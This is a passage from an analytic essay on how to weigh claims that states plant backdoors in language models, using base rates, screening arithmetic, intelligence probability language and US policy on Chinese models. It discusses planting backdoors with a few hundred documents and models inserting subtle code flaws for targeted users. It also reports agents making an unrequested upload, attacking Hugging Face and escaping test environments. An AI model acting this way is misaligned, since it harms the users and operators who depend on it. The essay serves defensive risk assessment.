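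### Why the list gives no frequency

States were behind three of these eight cases, but 3 in 8 is not a base rate, because these are famous cases and fame has little to do with how common such cases are. If an intelligence service keeps its secret, the case never gets onto the list. Accusations make news when they appear, while a later failure to confirm them gets less attention. There is also no list of the many thousands of products that have faced no accusation.

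Suppose 10 of 1,000 products contain a state-planted backdoor, and journalists and security firms wrongly accuse another 10. If investigators expose only one of the real backdoors, 1 of the 11 public accusations is true, or 9%. If they expose five, 5 of the 15 are true, or 33%. In both cases, 1% of products contain a backdoor. So even a complete record of which past accusations were true would not show how common backdoors are, unless one also knew what fraction of backdoors are exposed.

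### Has anyone proved one in a language model?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly proved that a state planted a backdoor in a released language model. Shopifreaks' news digest *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises an August report by Viola Zhou of Rest of World. Zhou found no documented case in a major Chinese model, although US officials cite backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Datasaur (2026), which helps customers use open-weight models, writes that the security firm HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors.

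In November two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists among its findings that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding concerns the limits of testing and doesn't report a backdoor. The chairmen's foreword also describes an attacker who broke into South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. That is serious misuse, but it doesn't belong in this reference class because the model did what the attacker wanted. The report has a classified annex, which may contain more.

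How reassuring is it that nobody has proved a case? That depends on how likely people are to expose a backdoor if there is one. The rule of three, which set a limit on how often Qwen attempts an upload, also works here. If nobody has exposed a backdoor in n models, the highest share of backdoored models that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is about:

3 / (n × chance of exposing a backdoor)

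For 500 models, this gives:

| Chance that someone would have exposed a backdoor by now | Highest compatible share of models with one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 1% | 60% |

The lower rows are plausible. The XZ backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, but public evidence about Dual EC took seven years to emerge, and proof about Crypto AG took fifty. DeepSeek released R1 less than two years ago, and existing scanners miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant. The clean record so far makes crude, easily noticed backdoors unlikely to be common in popular models, but it is much weaker evidence against subtle ones.

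### Screening 500 models

A low base rate also makes positive results hard to interpret. Suppose that a company screens 500 models, and exactly one has a planted backdoor. The test catches a real backdoor 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These are the average results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clean models | 25 | 474 | 499 |

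The chance that a flagged model has the backdoor is:

0.8 / (0.8 + 25) = about 3%

About 97% of the alarms are false, although the test classifies 95% of the models correctly. A flag still raises a model's chance of having the backdoor from 0.2% to 3%, and a pass lowers it from 0.2% to about 0.04%.

If a flagged model failed a second test, the 3% would rise to 34%, and a third failure would raise it to 89%. But this works only if the tests make independent mistakes, so the second test should work differently from the first.

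In this example, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.16% for a flag to mean that a backdoor is more likely than not. Showing that a test is that good would take about 1,900 clean models without a false alarm. The published evidence falls well short of this. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a detector with 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. But the detector was tested on a model already known to contain a backdoor, and the paper leaves tests on several models and on more than 1,000 responses to future work. Even 100 harmless responses without a false alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of 3%. If that rate applied to whole models, the detector would flag about 15 of the 499 clean ones.

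### Can people learn to use base rates?

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals nearly the same problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The answer is about 2% if the test never misses a case. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

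An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1973) suggests why people make this mistake. Participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the chance that each was an engineer. One group had read that the descriptions came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that there were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been more than five times as high in the first group:

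(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.4

The average estimates were 55% and 50%. Participants who got no description used the proportions correctly. Participants evidently understood base rates but largely ignored them once they had a story about a particular person. The story of a login page for Uyghurs with no working login can lead readers to ignore base rates in the same way.

One remedy is to present the problem as counts of cases, called natural frequencies, as in the screening table. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that this raised the share of correct solutions from 16% to 46%. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles and found a smaller average increase, from about 4% to 24%, so most people without training still get such problems wrong even with this format.

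Training works better. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught some people to turn percentages into counts and others to put the percentages into Bayes' formula. Those who learned to use counts did better straight afterwards and kept the skill longer. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, Steib and colleagues (2025) compared four short courses with no course. All four helped, and the best one taught natural frequencies with a tree diagram.

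David Mandel tested this kind of instruction on 43 intelligence analysts in 2015. After a brief lesson in organising the numbers, their probabilities fitted Bayes' rule better and more often added up to 100%. But he tested the same people on similar problems immediately before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The experiment also doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

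Forecasting tournaments are more realistic than textbook problems because participants have to find the base rate themselves. In a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers predicted geopolitical events, and the organisers gave some of them less than an hour of training. One of the training's main lessons was to begin with a reference class. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report that the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A 10% improvement would lower an average score from 0.20 to 0.18.

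The gain is modest, but larger than most experiments on ACH found. It came from many participants answering real questions over several years. The training also covered several other skills, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from reference classes.

For a claim that a state planted a backdoor in a model, finding a base rate is harder than learning to use one. Forecasters can look up how often, say, a ceasefire has lasted six months, but an analyst trained to use base rates would still need to find one for such backdoors.

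### Does a capable, motivated state deserve a higher prior?

Many people who work on national security would call a prior of 1% or 2% naive. The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment and DJI drones, and believe the same pattern is emerging. This is a fairly weak argument about backdoors, because the chairmen describe cheap technology that became expensive to remove before Washington acted, not a hidden function that someone found in it.

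A better argument, which doesn't depend on those companies, is that China has intelligence services that want access to foreign systems and a law that obliges companies to help them. A developer could very probably plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes how a model could write secure code most of the time but insert subtle flaws for particular organisations, and how hard this would be to detect. The potential reach is also large. According to War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), Chinese models handled 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% a year later. There is also a precedent, since at least two states with a motive, the means and little fear of discovery used Crypto AG to compromise foreign systems for decades.

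But a state that wants access can instead steal passwords, exploit ordinary bugs or ask a company for its app's logs. Hiding something in open weights is risky because anyone can keep a copy and examine it years later with better tools. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a plan by Beijing to make the world depend on Chinese models, and discovery would damage that plan too. However, the CIA accepted a similar commercial risk with Crypto AG, and a model's weights are far harder to understand than a cipher machine.

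People who argue for a high prior also need to decide how detectable backdoors are. In August 2026 another article in Just Security listed backdoors among the things that testers can measure, and predicted that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard that covered backdoors, jailbreaks and political alignment. If tests for backdoors are that good, the lack of a proven case is evidence that they are rare. That evidence is weak if backdoors are nearly undetectable, as the earlier article says, but then failing a test wouldn't show much either.

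The argument from motive supports the claim that some model has a backdoor much more than the claim that a particular model does. Suppose that each of 500 models independently has a 1% chance of containing one. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Someone can be almost certain that a state has planted a backdoor in some AI model and still think it 99% likely that the model they are assessing has none.

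If backdoors are in fact more common, screening becomes more useful. With the same test as before:

| Models with a backdoor, out of 500 | Chance that a flagged model has one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 25 | 46% |
| 50 | 64% |

A higher prior matters less for CrowdStrike's result than one might expect. With the invented probabilities from the DeepSeek example, a reader who starts at 10% for sabotage ends at about 5% after accounting for the small size of the rise, or at about 20% if half of all saboteurs would accept such a weak effect. So a reader who accepts the argument from motive still has to ask whether a capable state would build something with so weak an effect.

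Without secret information, a prior of about 0.1% to 5% seems defensible for a planted backdoor in a particular widely used model. The prior for a state-ordered backdoor must be lower, since an employee, a contractor or an outsider could also have planted it. A prior well above this range would need evidence about the developer. The House report has an annex on Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. If a developer works for a military hacking unit, its models belong in a narrower class, and a higher prior for them is reasonable even though nobody has publicly proved a backdoor in that class either.

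## What can officials say and do before the question is settled?

A model with a 5% chance of having a planted backdoor probably doesn't have one, but protecting against one may still be worthwhile, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. An official who confuses whether a backdoor exists with whether to take precautions may exaggerate the evidence to justify a precaution, or reject a sensible one because nobody has proved there is a backdoor.

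### When is a precaution worth its cost?

On average, a precaution pays for itself if:

probability × loss avoided > cost

Suppose that a company sees a 5% chance that sabotaged code will cost it $10 million, and that a $200,000 safeguard would prevent this loss:

5% × $10,000,000 = $500,000

A safeguard that costs $200,000 and prevents a $10 million loss is worth buying if the probability that it will be needed is above 2%. At 5%, it is worth buying even though it will turn out to be unnecessary in 19 cases out of 20. Two analysts who put the probability at 3% and 50% disagree strongly about the model, but they can still agree to buy the safeguard.

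The 5% has to be the chance of the loss, not the chance that the backdoor exists. If only one backdoor in five led to a loss, a 5% chance of a backdoor would make the safeguard worth $100,000. The safeguard would also be worth less if it sometimes failed.

On the other hand, many safeguards also prevent accidents. Suppose that ordinary coding mistakes have a 10% chance of causing the same $10 million loss, and that a code review prevents half of all such losses, whatever their cause:

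| Source of the loss | Calculation | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 10% × $10 million × 50% | $500,000 |
| Sabotage | 5% × $10 million × 50% | $250,000 |

At a cost of $200,000, this review is worth buying even if the chance of sabotage is zero.

Under the rule, a $10 million loss counts as exactly ten times as bad as a $1 million loss. An organisation that would go bankrupt from the larger loss has good reason to be more cautious than the rule implies, as does a hospital whose patients could die.

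### How intelligence agencies express uncertainty

Officials still have to tell others how likely a claim is. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, assigns numbers to a list of probability words. British analysts use a similar list, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| American term | Range | Nearest British term | Range |
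|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its terms, so that nobody has to argue about whether a probability is 19% or 21%.

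Both systems report confidence separately from probability, as low, moderate or high. Probability describes how likely the claim is, and confidence how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a dispute might also say 50%, but with low confidence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things that confidence can refer to: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. The last matters most to an official deciding whether to act now or wait for more tests.

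People easily confuse confidence with probability. In January 2025 the CIA said, with "low confidence", that the Covid-19 pandemic was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. A reader could take this to mean that the CIA thought a research-related origin unlikely, but it meant that the evidence for the CIA's view was weak. To avoid this confusion, Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

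### Do readers understand the words?

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

An official scale doesn't help readers much if they have to look it up. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). When participants saw only the words, 32% of their interpretations matched Directive 203. Putting the numbers in brackets after the words raised this to 66%. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, didn't substantially improve the match.

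Officials who give a probability as a number may not need to put it into words as well. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words, numbers and a combination of both in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers worked better than words, and adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against an objection officials sometimes raise, that numbers make a guess look scientific and could encourage rash decisions. But when participants had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse. That overconfidence, together with the benefits of averaging,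 is a good reason to have several people make an estimate before anyone publishes it.

A recent American accusation shows why exact wording matters. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of training their models on huge numbers of answers from American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes this as "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" is used as Directive 203 defines it, the agencies see a 55% to 80% chance that the government knew. The executive summary gives no confidence level. Knowing about the training is much less than ordering it, and the accusation concerns how the companies obtained training data, not hidden behaviour in their models.

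### What should a government publish with an accusation?

Governments have more experience with accusations about cyberattacks than about AI models. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They divide the work into tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what kind of operation it was) and strategic (who was responsible and why) levels. Technical evidence is strongest at the tactical level, while the strategic level depends heavily on political judgement and other intelligence.

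Rid and Buchanan also argue that governments should often publish more detail than they are used to. Detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders correct and add to it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. But it can also reveal how the government obtained its information.

The attack on Sony Pictures illustrates the trade-off. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea and pointed briefly to similarities with earlier North Korean attacks. Many security specialists were unconvinced. Weeks later, the FBI's director added that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. In 2018 the US Justice Department published a 179-page criminal complaint against a North Korean programmer, which set out the links between accounts, malware and addresses in a form others could examine.

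Governments now commonly publish long technical advisories, often jointly with other countries. In August 2025, American agencies and foreign partners published one about Chinese state-sponsored hackers. According to CISA (2025), it drew on investigations in multiple countries and overlapped with security companies' reports on a group they call Salt Typhoon, so readers could compare the government's account with the companies'. A year later, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) ran to 36 pages.

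When an accusation names specific products and dates, outsiders can also find mistakes in it. According to the agencies' advisory on the six AI companies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The dates as printed cannot be right, but DeepSeek may have used these models for later versions, and the error doesn't refute the accusation.

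For an open-weight model, a government has little reason to keep the technical evidence secret, because publishing a test of public weights doesn't expose a spy or an intercepted message. An accusation should include:

- the exact version of the model and the settings
- the prompts, the raw outputs and the number of runs, including those in which nothing happened
- results for harmless control phrases and for models from other countries
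- a statement of what the government is alleging, for example that the model has a backdoor, that the company planted it, or that a state ordered it
- a probability and a confidence level for each of these allegations
- the other explanations that analysts considered, and why they thought them less likely

One exception is a working trigger. Publishing it could help criminals exploit every copy of the model, so the government should first warn the organisations that use the model. Another is evidence that a state ordered the behaviour, which probably does come from secret sources. In that case, the government can publish the technical evidence and say that the rest is secret, so that readers know which parts they can check.

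### What have governments done so far?

Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025. The United States has since gone further, mostly through rules for its own agencies and contractors.

The US defence law for fiscal year 2026 bans the Department of Defense from using AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence secretary can allow exceptions case by case, including for research and counterintelligence. The law also requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. According to ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws, the Pentagon had 30 days to remove the banned systems, and contractors may not use them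 in their work for the Pentagon.

The US then banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July 2026, although the Department of Homeland Security did not make it public until 19 October. According to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the order applies to 102 agencies and covers other companies' software built on DeepSeek's technology. The article reports finding no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek.

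Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, reports that the stated reasons for the ban include DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that China could obtain sensitive data. These are good reasons not to use DeepSeek's app, even without proof of a backdoor. They are much weaker reasons to ban software that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, because an ordinary chatbot there sends nothing to DeepSeek. A ban on that software needs a separate argument about the weights.

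Congress has also investigated private companies. In April 2026 two House committees announced an inquiry into the growing use of Chinese models, as House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes. They sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the answers:

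- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.
- Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

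The committees accepted that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Their 20 November report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

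Several bills would write country-of-origin rules into law. PYMNTS reports that the No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two newer proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would extend a federal ban to software that relies on Chinese models. A section of the Senate's next defence bill names ten Chinese developers and would also cover "derivative models", which others have substantially derived from restricted models by methods such as fine-tuning or distillation. Neither proposal was law in October, and no general ban applied to private companies.

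A rule that also covers models derived from a banned one would stop sellers from evading the ban by renaming the model, but a model's origin predicts its behaviour poorly. DeepSeek's own distilled models showed almost none of R1's censorship, although CrowdStrike found that one of them wrote weaker code. The rule could also cover a version of Qwen that Hirundo retrained to remove the suspected problem.

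Rules about training data would be even harder to follow. A text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have required contractors to keep records verifying the origin of all the data used to train, test and evaluate their AI systems. Since few developers publish their training data, a contractor could rarely do this for an open-weight model, whether Chinese or American.

### Broad restriction or use with controls?

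The strongest argument for acting early is that waiting can be expensive. House committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino point out that a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can copy, adapt and rename them.

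This argument depends on how likely removal is and how much more it would cost later. When a company has a 5% chance of eventually having to remove a model, the decision rule favours replacing it now only if removing it later would cost more than 20 times as much, counting any harm in the meantime. At a 50% chance, later removal need only cost more than twice as much. A company can make later removal cheaper by regularly testing a substitute, so that a switch takes days instead of the six months DoorDash estimated.

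Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, makes a different case, which doesn't depend on proving sabotage. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that Chinese law obliges every company to assist state intelligence work, and that widely used Chinese models give Beijing leverage and spread weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". But his six recommendations are mostly about finding out more. They include publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, testing practices for cloud companies, and a classified testing programme. So one can consider the threat serious without concluding that a general ban should come first.

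Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, opposes an outright ban. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) gives three reasons why American companies use Chinese models: they are cheap, they run on a company's own hardware, and they are good at security work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without having to send anything sensitive outside the company.

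The Chinese government also objects to the restrictions. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes China's foreign and commerce ministries accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

Much of the disagreement between the American camps is about whether companies would use the controls. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "as always" ignore security to save money. If he is right, companies allowed to use the models with controls will often skip the controls. Governments could respond by making the controls compulsory for sensitive work, whichever country a model comes from. That would be harder to enforce than a ban on named developers, but it would also cover American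 models that write insecure code or break out of their test environments.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Restricting network access is the best protection against unrequested uploads. An agent should have access to only the network addresses, passwords and cloud keys its task requires. Cohere's sandbox stopped Qwen's upload this way, and would have done so whether the cause was a backdoor or an unintended behaviour. An agent could still send data through a permitted site.

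The main safeguard for generated code is review by people, scanners and preferably a model from another developer. R1's code needs this review even when the prompt contains no political cue. Important software also needs testers who try to break in, as Hirundo did. A skilled saboteur could still hide a flaw that all these checks miss.

The reported gaps in code security appear when the prompt names a customer, so an easier step is for a company to replace the name with a neutral placeholder and restore it later. This won't always work, because a coding agent may find the name elsewhere in the project.

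A company should also test the exact version of the model it plans to use, with the instructions and tools it will have, and repeat the tests after any change. These tests are good at finding frequent problems but will usually miss something as rare as Qwen's upload attempt. Network restrictions matter most for such rare events because they work even if no one has seen the problem before.

### Decisions that depend on the cause

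| Decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Restrict an agent's network access | Agents sometimes do things that nobody requested |
| Review generated code | The code sometimes contains serious flaws |
| Ban models from one country | Their origin creates a risk that testing and controls can't manage well enough |
| Sanction a company for sabotage | The company planted the behaviour or knowingly allowed it |
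| Accuse a government of ordering it | The government ordered or arranged it |

An unnecessary code review wastes some money, but a false accusation harms people who did nothing wrong and makes the next accusation less believable. It is worth making an accusation only if:

probability it is true × benefit if true > probability it is false × harm if false

If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good, an accusation has to be more than 80% likely to be true to be worth making. If the probability is only 5%, the benefit would have to be more than 19 times the harm. The same evidence can therefore easily justify a network restriction but fall far short of justifying sanctions.

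American officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies for copying American models. Uren reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that sanctions and export blacklisting would be "on the table". Officials would need evidence of copying to support that threat, which a test of insecure code would not provide.

Bans based on origin are harder to classify. A government that distrusts a developer because of the laws it operates under can ban its models without claiming that any of them contains a backdoor. If it instead cites insecure code, it has to explain why the ban includes Kimi, which had a lower vulnerability score than Claude in Booz Allen's test.

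### A model assessment of the Qwen upload

The assessment below follows this section's advice by giving numbers alongside words for likelihood and stating confidence in a separate sentence. Its estimate for a state order starts somewhat below the prior of 0.1% to 5% for a planted backdoor. The final range is a judgement that weighs the attempt itself, which raises the estimate, against the variety of addresses in Check Point's replays, which lowers it.

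> Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next very likely (85–95%) started an upload that nobody had requested. There is a remote chance (0.1–2%) that the Chinese government ordered or arranged this behaviour. Confidence in the second estimate is low, because the public evidence comes from one recorded attempt and Alibaba has not explained it. The main alternatives are that the model picked up the habit in training exercises or imitated an attack during a task about malware. Someone could also have planted the behaviour without a government's involvement. A written order, or proof that a Chinese agency had rented the storage bucket, would raise the estimate greatly. Finding a trigger that reliably made the model send data to one address would raise it somewhat. Evidence that other countries' models make similar attempts at a similar rate would lower it.
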